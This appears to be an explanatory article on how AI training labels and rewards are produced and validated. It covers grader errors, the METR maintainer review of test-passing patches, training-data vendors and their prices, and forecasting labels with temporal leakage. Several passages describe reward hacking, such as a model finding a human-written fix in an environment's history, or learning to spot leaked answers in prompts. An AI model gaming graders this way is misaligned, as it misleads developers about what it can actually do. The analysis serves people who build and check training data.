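# Where AI training data about the real world comes from, and how its validity is checked

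## What does it mean for training data to reflect the real world?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train language models on two kinds of data. The first is text, mostly written by people, which the model learns to continue. The second is records of how good particular answers and actions were, such as whether a sum was right, whether a program crashed, or which of two replies readers preferred. These records can come from sources as different as a proof checker, a doctor who reads a chatbot's advice, or a patient's recovery. Whether such a record reflects the real world depends on where it came from and how developers interpret it.

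### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum, over every position t in a text, of log P(x_t | x_<t), the log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it. The text already contains the right answer to each prediction, so no one has to supply it separately. But the answer is right only in the sense that it matches the text, so pretraining rewards a model for correctly predicting the next word of a sentence even when the sentence is false.

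Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples, which pair an instruction with a good response. The *label*, the right answer or score recorded for an example, is now a response that somebody chose as worth copying. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data behind these stages. The model *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception because its developers released every stage and data point.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by attempting tasks instead of copying examples. It usually attempts each task several times inside an *environment*, the software setting that determines what it can do (run code, search files, click buttons). A *grader*, which may be a program, a person or another language model (a *model judge*), gives each attempt a score called the *reward*. Training then changes the weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke &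 Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage, compares it to sculpture because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one the model never makes.

"Better-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. A common one, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the model's other attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, the score of attempt i in a group of G attempts is its reward minus the group's mean:

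A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 gives each right attempt a score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek's original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scores in the first example to about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division because it biases training, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the effect to how much weight problems of different difficulty receive.

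The method does not check whether the grader's rewards are correct, and mistaken passes do the most harm on hard problems. If only one attempt in 16 passes, that attempt scores +0.94, close to the maximum, so if the grader passed it by mistake, training strongly reinforces the mistake. If a model correctly solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the grader wrongly passes 1% of incorrect attempts, about a third of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, so tasks near that floor are in use.

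*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the loop at full scale. At each step, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million answers over 10,400 steps. A rule-based grader compared the final answer to each mathematics problem with the known one and ran code against prepared test cases. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any training on worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

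### Where a label comes from

The five million verdicts can come from three sources. An *outcome* is what happened in the world after a decision, answer or prediction, such as whether the bridge held or the user kept the edit. An *automatic check* is a program that compares an attempt with something fixed beforehand, such as an answer key. A *judgement* is an assessment of the attempt by a person or a model.

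In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) emphasize the difference between judging an action before it has had any effect and measuring its consequences. They call the first "prejudgement", as when an expert reads a health assistant's advice and rates it good. They prefer "grounded rewards", which measure consequences, such as the user's resting heart rate some months later. They argue that a model trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides one for the recipe, while a pastry chef who only reads the recipe does not.

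Their category is broad, though. It includes readings from a materials simulator, which is a program somebody wrote, and "likes", which are real events but may have little to do with whether the user was well served. Their leading example of learning from experience, the mathematics system AlphaProof, generated a hundred million proofs using a formal proving system, which checks proofs automatically. Calling a signal grounded therefore doesn't establish what it measures. That varies by source, as the example of a single piece of software shows.

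### One software fix, three signals

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it opens an empty file, and a model writes a patch, a set of edits meant to stop the crash. The first signal of whether the patch works comes within seconds or minutes, when a grader runs the project's tests. One test failed before the patch and should now pass, and older tests should still pass. Running them takes little besides computer time, so a developer can check each of several million attempts this way. Passing the tests shows that the code behaves properly in the cases somebody wrote tests for.

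A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code. This takes a skilled person's time, but the maintainer may see problems that no test covers, for instance that the patch breaks a neighbouring feature or will be hard to maintain. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools). The maintainers did not know who or what had written the patches, which answered real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 such reports that uses tests to grade patches. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, so a passed test, used as a label, often disagrees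 with a maintainer's decision. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one try each, with no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do.

Anyone who treats "passes the tests" as if it meant "a maintainer would merge this" is using a *proxy*, something measurable in place of what one wants to know. A patch that passes and deserves refusal is a *false positive*. A good patch that fails the tests is a *false negative*, and these seem to be much rarer in this collection: the maintainers also looked at failing patches for 27 of the problems and found a valid one for a single problem. (People had screened the collection beforehand for tests that would fail valid fixes.)

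The number of false positives, however, depends on what the label is taken to mean. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem, and others only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An untidy patch that stops the crash has the right label if the label means "the crash is gone", but the wrong one if it means "fit to merge". *Validity*, whether a label reflects what its users take it to reflect, therefore depends on both the label and the claim made about it.

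*Reliability* is whether repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. Tests are very reliable, since they nearly always give the same result when run twice on the same patch. Maintainers are less consistent. When METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Some of the shortfall may be due to the artificial setting, in which reviewers lacked their usual automated tools, but a good part of it looks like ordinary disagreement over the last details of a patch. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted agents' patches at a third to a half of the rate at which agents passed the tests. Tests are therefore more reliable than maintainers' reviews but less valid as a measure of whether a patch is fit to merge.

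A real project's acceptance of a change is often weaker evidence of quality than METR's careful reviews. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes have no recorded human review, so a dataset may mark a change as "merged" even though nobody carefully assessed it. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), an analysis of 1,210 merged fixes by agents, concludes that merging does not reliably reflect the quality of the code afterwards.

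The third signal is that the patched program runs for months without fault. It is the slowest and most demanding to collect, because the code has to go out to users, who bear the risk if it is wrong, and somebody has to trace later faults back to their cause. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced faults for 4,505 merged changes made by agents. They first flagged any change that was followed within 30 days by a bug fix in the same project touching one of the same files. This rule flagged 22.9% of the changes. Human annotators and a model judge then read the pairs to see whether the later fix corrected the earlier change, which left 4.5% of the changes. The rule alone would have overstated the problem about fivefold, and the corrected figure relies on judgement, so an outcome label can have the weaknesses of judgement too. Half of the follow-up fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

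Thirty days is still a short time. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) finds that programmers fix many faults within a week, but that most of the rest survive for months or years. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues collected 26 security fixes to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system that had passed review but later proved incomplete or wrong. Most of the errors were discovered after 50 to 200 days, and one went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often fixes fail, but a label assigned on day 30 would have marked most of these fixes as sound.

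A lack of reported problems doesn't prove that code is good either, because nobody may be running the broken part. Researchers sometimes instead measure how long new code stays unchanged. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed merged code for at least five months. They point out that a later change does not imply a defect, since programmers also edit code to add features. In a second paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they compared ways of measuring and found that the conclusion depended on a statistical choice, even though the changes themselves were on record. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed code by one agent, Devin, sooner than human code. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, three did.

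Each signal in this sequence comes later, takes more resources to collect and covers more of what a fix should achieve. But later signals can still miss problems that earlier ones catch. A tired reviewer can miss an error that a test catches, and code that a reviewer would find unreadable can run smoothly for months.

These errors would do less damage if they stayed random, but reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the grader passes, so a model that hits a loophole by accident can learn to exploit it repeatedly. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward without doing the task as intended. In the software fix example, a carelessly prepared environment may still contain the project's later history, where the model can look up the fix that a human eventually wrote. The patch then works, but the reward is misleading because the developer wanted it to show that the model could repair the fault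 itself. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a training task. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neural network graders are prone to reward hacking, so the company did not use them for mathematics and programming.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A *checkable task* is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong. An *open-ended task* has many acceptable results and no complete automatic check. The software fix is partly checkable and partly open-ended, because a program can check whether the crash is gone but not whether the design is sensible.

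In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A sudoku has the first four. A new diet has almost none, because although anyone can propose one in a sentence, it would take years to find out whether it benefits a population. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly says that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

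Tests for a software fix are fast and easy to run at scale, but METR's results suggest that they track quality rather poorly. Observing the fix over months of use comes closer to measuring the quality that matters, but it is too slow. Most of what makes a signal convenient for training has no bearing on its validity, and developers under pressure to train at scale have reason to favour convenient signals.

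Tasks can also move along the scale. Wei observes that preparation makes checking easier. With an answer key, a program can instantly mark a hard competition problem, and a good set of tests does something similar for code. Formal proof is at the far end of the scale, where the check covers everything the task asks for. For tasks further back, people can write down part of what a good answer needs in a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a checkable task as a rubric with a single criterion.

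Developers have moved along this scale in both directions. Reinforcement learning for chatbots first relied on judgements. *Labellers*, people whom developers pay to write, score or correct training examples, compared pairs of responses. Developers then trained a second model to predict the labellers' preferences and used its predictions as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues note that such reward models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting. Barber and Denain date the shift to checkable rewards from OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* described a similar method in January 2025. For some developers, checkable rewards replaced reward models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can unambiguously check the response to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data, so there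 was no need for a reward model whose noise might swamp the training. Developers continued to use preference ratings where no such check existed. DeepSeek used them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 steps of training because longer use risked reward hacking. In 2025 developers began to extend reinforcement learning to professional work, using rubrics for medical and scientific questions and simulated office software in which models file expense reports or update customer records. They bought much of this material from a growing market in training tasks.

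## Who produces the tasks and judgements that AI companies train on?

AI companies get training tasks from their own staff, firms that recruit experts, start-ups that build environments, and software companies that help copy their own products. Most of this trade is private. The published figures come largely from the sellers, company documents that reporters have seen, or unnamed people in the business.

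### The suppliers

The firms that recruit experts are the largest outside suppliers. Mercor, based in San Francisco, began in 2023 by matching technology companies with engineers abroad. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, so many AI developers asked Mercor for professionals to produce training data that it changed its business. Its competitors include Surge, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. Barber and Denain report that these firms used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. Scale AI says that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main attraction of the established firms is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire.

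Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026). Far fewer work at any one time. The company pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Foody said in a 2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, that the experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, which is equivalent to about 4,800 people working full-time. All these figures come from Mercor.

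There is stronger evidence for Mercor's revenue. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* uses financial documents to report gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models). The much larger figure from the Turkish news site bianet, roughly $2 billion a year by June, is an annualised rate, which projects a recent pace over twelve months. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion.

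Outside estimates of the other firms' revenue vary widely. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge had $1.2 billion of annualised revenue in 2024, with about 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees, while *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts its annual revenue closer to $1 billion. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, but Bloomberg reported about $870 million. Several AI companies mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta absorbed much of it, because they did not want a rival to see which data they wanted.

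Pay depends on the work. In October 2026 recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In late 2025 Mercor offered $16 an hour for a general project that included ranking models' responses. Average daily pay per contractor has probably risen. Business Insider reported that in autumn 2025 Mercor paid its more than 30,000 contractors a total of $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. The figures for August 2026 work out at about $133 each, which could reflect higher rates, longer hours or both.

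The environment start-ups are much smaller. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some copy consumer websites such as DoorDash so that a model can practise ordering food, others copy workplace software such as Slack or Salesforce, and a few, like Mechanize, focus on programming tasks. These start-ups are becoming less distinct from the recruiters. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

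Software companies know the edge cases in their own products better than anyone building a copy. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain don't know the terms, but think it likely that the software companies often help to build environments or tasks. By contrast, Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has tightened limits on automated access to products like Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy.

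AI companies are also doing more of the work themselves. OpenAI is building an in-house data team and runs a private platform, Feather, for its contractors, while xAI has hired "AI tutors" since it launched. Working in-house lets companies avoid paying a vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret. Their staff may also know more about some tasks, such as AI research, than any outside recruit.

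### From an expert's case to a training task

Programming tasks need little new expert labour, because programmers have already left records of problems, fixes and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, turns these records into tasks. The process starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. Software selects the changes that the project accepted, that describe the problem adequately and that add or alter tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests. A task is kept only if at least one test fails before the human fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and no other test breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. To get more, developers can have a model add bugs to working code and keep those that make an existing test fail.

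Legal or financial work leaves no comparable public archive, so an expert has to write the task. In one legal example from Foody's talk, a lawyer from a large firm writes a scenario based on a project they worked on. The lawyer then outlines a data room, the collection of messages, emails and files that people on such a case would share, including details such as file sizes. Language models help the lawyer fill the data room with documents.

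Mercor then loads the documents into a working copy of Google's office software, which must start in the same condition for every attempt. In Scale AI's environments, for instance, developers can reset the data after each run, so that a file deleted in one attempt is not missing from the next.

The lawyer then writes the prompt. In this example, the model must use the contents of the data room to compare two companies' maximum total liability under an oil and petroleum law. The next step is to write the grader, which here is a rubric. A rubric is fairly easy to write for a narrow question whose answer is a definite figure. For a slide presentation, Foody says, the writer has to foresee perhaps ten good versions and dozens of possible mistakes. Tasks in office software sometimes allow a more reliable check, because a program can inspect whether the customer's record changed without relying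 on the model's own report.

Before selling the task, Mercor tests it on the model that the buyer wants to improve. The model makes ten attempts, the grader scores them, and human and automated reviewers look for scores that don't fit the work. If the rubric doesn't rank the attempts in the order that people would, somebody rewrites it.

Foody argues that experts must write the prompts and rubrics because a model cannot reliably identify its own mistakes. A model might get half the criteria in a rubric right and half wrong, he says, which is too noisy for training. Foody's company, Mercor, sells expert labour, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Kourabi and Patel are more optimistic about model-written rubrics, though they agree that AI companies currently buy mostly human work.

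### Prices, and what buyers mean by quality

Barber and Denain give the most detailed account of prices, based on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI companies and newer AI companies. Half spoke to them on calls and half replied in writing. Several independently said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare for complex programming work. Foody gives a wider range of $50 to $10,000, and explains that ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before any profit.

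A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee had seen figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. If each supports 300, the simple website adds about $67 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a version that the vendor can also sell to the buyer's rivals. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

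Foody says some customers pay $2,000 a task, and that certain leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At that price, 50,000 tasks would cost $100 million a month, about what Mercor received from all its customers in an average month of early 2026. Orders that large must therefore be rare or cost much less per task.

There are no good statistics for the industry as a whole. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, with most of the money coming from about five buyers. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. For comparison, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, including what it used to serve customers, in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO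 filing opens the books*.

Barber and Denain conclude that computing costs far exceed environment costs. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, a 2025 estimate by ddkang, seems to contradict them because it counts only the additional computing for training after pretraining. On that narrower comparison, data can easily cost more than computing. Foody describes a run in which Mercor trained an existing model on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million.

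Computing costs also give buyers a reason to avoid cheap, faulty tasks. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If a $200 task has a faulty grader, the developer wastes twelve times the task's price on computing, in addition to any harm to the model.

Reward hacking remains buyers' first concern, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to close the loopholes in a grader. Foody adds realism as a concern, and a researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors have a language model hastily write a buggy copy of a website, which is no use for training. Buyers also want a steady range of difficulty, and tasks that draw on common skills so that progress on one helps with others.

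The interviewees said that maintaining this quality at scale limits growth more than finding experts does. Mercor's numbers fit that view: its network is more than 150 times the size of its reported workforce, and it claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. A good lawyer can still write a poor task, because the writer needs to know roughly what current models can do, as well as knowing the profession, and anticipate how a model might satisfy the rubric without doing the work. A supervisor with the same skills then has to review the task, keep contractors motivated, and make sure they aren't handing the work to a language model. Such supervisors are hard to find. One founder said that the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. These are impressions, though, and Barber and Denain give no figure for how often finished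 tasks are faulty.

### How hard a task should be

Training needs both successes and failures, so vendors run trial attempts to estimate a task's success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
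| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |

An alternative to the 2–3% minimum success rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted is at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The two standards are not quite the same. A task with a true success rate of 2% fails the 64-attempt test about a quarter of the time, and a task with a rate of only 0.5% passes the 128-attempt test nearly half the time. The number of attempts matters in training too. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model with a 2% success rate would get no successes, and so learn nothing, 72% of the time. Foody looks for tasks that a model usually fails on the first try but completes once or twice in 16, a rate of roughly 6% to 13%. Learning from such tasks takes less computing.

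If a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be very hard, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. More attempts cannot settle which. One founder's solution is to have another expert attempt the task without seeing the answer, which is called a blind solve. If that person succeeds, the task is possible and may be worth keeping. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model becomes able to solve some of the 0% tasks as training proceeds.

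One successful attempt doesn't prove that a task can be solved, because the grader may have passed it wrongly. If a task is impossible but its grader wrongly passes 1% of attempts, the chance that the task appears solvable is 47% after 64 attempts and 72% after 128 (second row of the table). The task would often meet the buyer's minimum, and every attempt that training reinforced would be wrong. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to read the successful attempts instead of just counting them.

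Tasks can also become too easy. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts still almost always contains both successes and failures, so the model can still learn from the task, but the same computing power may achieve more on a harder one. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task, so a stronger model needs new tasks, but AI companies reuse the copied software for later models.

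### What the packaged task leaves out

In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, recalls a family living in their car. She saw the children at school every two days and called their mother every three or four days. After several months, the family had a stable home and the children began to do better at school.

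Kozak works for Mercor in the evenings, on a team of about 40 within a project of hundreds. She writes prompts about fictional cases. In one, the model must write the social and developmental history of a primary school pupil who needs a special education plan. The case file contains notes from interviews with the parent and child, a review of school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers.

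Writing such a history is a real part of her job, and an experienced social worker can judge whether it is sound. But the interviews are already over when the task begins, so the model does not have to win the mother's trust, notice what the child avoids mentioning, or decide whom to call next. Kozak estimates that the human side makes up about 70% of effective social work. Because the pupil is fictional, the history also can't lead to an outcome like the family's new home, and can only be judged as a piece of writing.

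Foody describes a similar gap in office work. When he asks people how much of their job involves others, most say 60% or 70%, but he guesses that only about 1% of tests for models measure work with others. Both figures are loose, though as a seller he has little reason to exaggerate what his product lacks. He also says that developers mostly don't yet train agents on tasks that take more than ten hours. He expects the next steps to be simulated colleagues and tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

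Even the documents are partly reconstructed. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, a TechCrunch article from October 2025, describes how AI companies turn to former employees for knowledge that their old employers keep private. A former banker can explain how people build a financial model, but can't bring the bank's files. Foody says that an agent needs to know both how to do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems and standards. Experts can supply the first kind of knowledge from memory much better than the second. Scale AI says that it builds incomplete data and conflicting records into its environments. That helps, but somebody still has to choose which records conflict, and a real office has confusion that nobody planned.

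### Deadlines and cancellations

The conditions in which people write and score tasks can affect the labels. The evidence is specific testimony from a few workers, without error rates. Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to bianet under a pseudonym, worked on a project for a leading AI company. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and Victoria's billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them or about faulty tasks.

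Workers who lose pay for exceeding the time limit have a reason to submit answers without checking them, particularly on difficult cases, where checking matters most. Changing rubrics also make scores less reliable, because the same response may score differently on Friday than on Monday. Unless the buyer records which version of the rubric applied, the difference looks like disagreement between labellers.

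Ending a project suddenly removes workers who have learned its standard. In late 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen, which employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor offered them a new project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Two workers said the new tasks looked similar. Managers had earlier told contractors that Musen would run until the end of the year. Mercor disputed parts of the account and said its work is temporary by nature.

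Katya, a writer in Dzieza's feature, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. She had to define an ideal answer without being told whose model it was for or what the client wanted from it. The project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Mercor next offered her work rating chatbot conversations. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and a training session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid that this work would end suddenly too, so she kept rating until she had to sleep.

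## When can events and physical measurements supply the right answer?

Elections and court cases have results that anyone can look up, and a laboratory can measure what a protein does. Developers can use these results and measurements as labels without asking an expert to judge the model's answer. But the model has to answer without knowing the result, and somebody still has to establish what the result was.

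### Turning old news into forecasting questions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on events that had already happened but that, as far as they knew, its pretraining text did not cover. They choose a date and freeze a collection of news articles at that point. Their software uses only those articles to write a yes-or-no question that later events will settle. The model reads articles from before the date, reasons about them and states a probability. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads later news to establish what happened. Gemini never sees the forecast, so the forecast cannot influence its verdict. The team discards any question that Gemini cannot settle with high confidence.

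The team trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model made four forecasts per question, and training favoured those that scored above the mean of the four. The team then tested it on 500 questions from the same software and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website, all with forecast dates in February 2025 or later.

The results use two measures, the Brier score and calibration error. Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in a weather journal in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events actually happen. If events that a model calls 80% likely happen only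 60% of the time, the error for that group of forecasts is 0.2.

| Test questions | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (293) | Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Metaculus (293) | Calibration error | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Generated (500) | Brier score | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Generated (500) | Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.060 |

The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239 on the Metaculus questions and 0.248 on the generated ones, so combining several guesses does not explain the gain. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many weights.

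However, the untrained model did barely better than someone who always says 50%. Most events that people ask about don't happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues generated and later settled 1,499 questions for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), and 29% ended in "yes". Somebody who said 29% every time would score about 0.206 on that set without reading any news. Turtel and colleagues do not compare their model with such a forecaster, so part of the improvement may come from learning that "no" is the more common answer. They also work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating this kind of data, so replication by other groups is more important than usual.

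### Why an honest probability earns the most

The reward in *Future-as-Label* is the log score: the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of an event is q and the model says p, its expected reward is

q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. The model therefore does best, on average, by stating the true chance. With a true chance of 70%, the rewards are:

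| Model says | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.93 |

Exaggerating a forecast improves the score slightly when the event happens and worsens it much more when it doesn't, so forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The Brier score, where lower is better, is also strictly proper. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². When q is 70%, that is 0.21 for reporting 70% and about 0.27 for reporting 95%.

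The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that gives 0.1% to an event that then happens loses 6.9 points under the log score, but can never lose more than 1 under the Brier score. The forecasting company Mantic tried both. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training was steadier with the Brier score, possibly because a few very bad forecasts cannot dominate the updates.

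A proper scoring rule rewards a model for giving the forecast its evidence supports, even if that evidence is poor. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The first is the difference between the best forecast all the available news would support and the best forecast from what the model read. The second is the difference between the best forecast from what the model read and the forecast it gave. Shrinking either part improves the score on the final forecast, so the score alone does not show whether the model has become better at research or only less overconfident.

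### When the future leaks into the past

Any method that uses old events has to hide what came after them, usually with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They limited Google searches on 393 settled Metaculus questions to pages from before each question opened, then had a model check the 38,879 returned pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page revealed major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

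Some pages had an old publication date but newer content. For instance, a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An old article could also have a sidebar linking to current news. The absence of an event could reveal an answer too. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 without a war answered the question of whether one would occur by 2024.

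To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. This difference is larger than the gain from training in *Future-as-Label*. The same model served as judge and forecaster, so it could misread a page the same way in both roles, but its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 134 pages.

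Turtel and colleagues used publishers' timestamps instead of a search engine's filter, and left out articles without a clear timestamp. A timestamp does not rule out later edits, though. Stricter filtering reduces leaks of later information but does not eliminate them. In an audit for *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter still stated later facts. At that rate (1.37%), a forecaster who reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about a quarter of questions, if the leaks were randomly distributed.

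A question can also leak its answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had a model write questions from news articles that already reported the answers. After the first rounds of selection, more than 40% of the questions still contained the answer in their wording or background notes. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the prompt. Training helped once the team removed the leaks, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. Turtel and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each question only from articles that predate the answer.

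A model may also remember the outcome from pretraining. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. Chandak and colleagues, who used smaller models from the same family, found no official cutoff date. They trained on events up to April 2025, when the developer released the weights, and tested only on later ones. The test events in *Future-as-Label* begin in February 2025, so some may have been in the model's pretraining text. The untrained model would have had the same advantage, which limits the bias in the comparison, but training could have taught the model to make better use of what it remembered.

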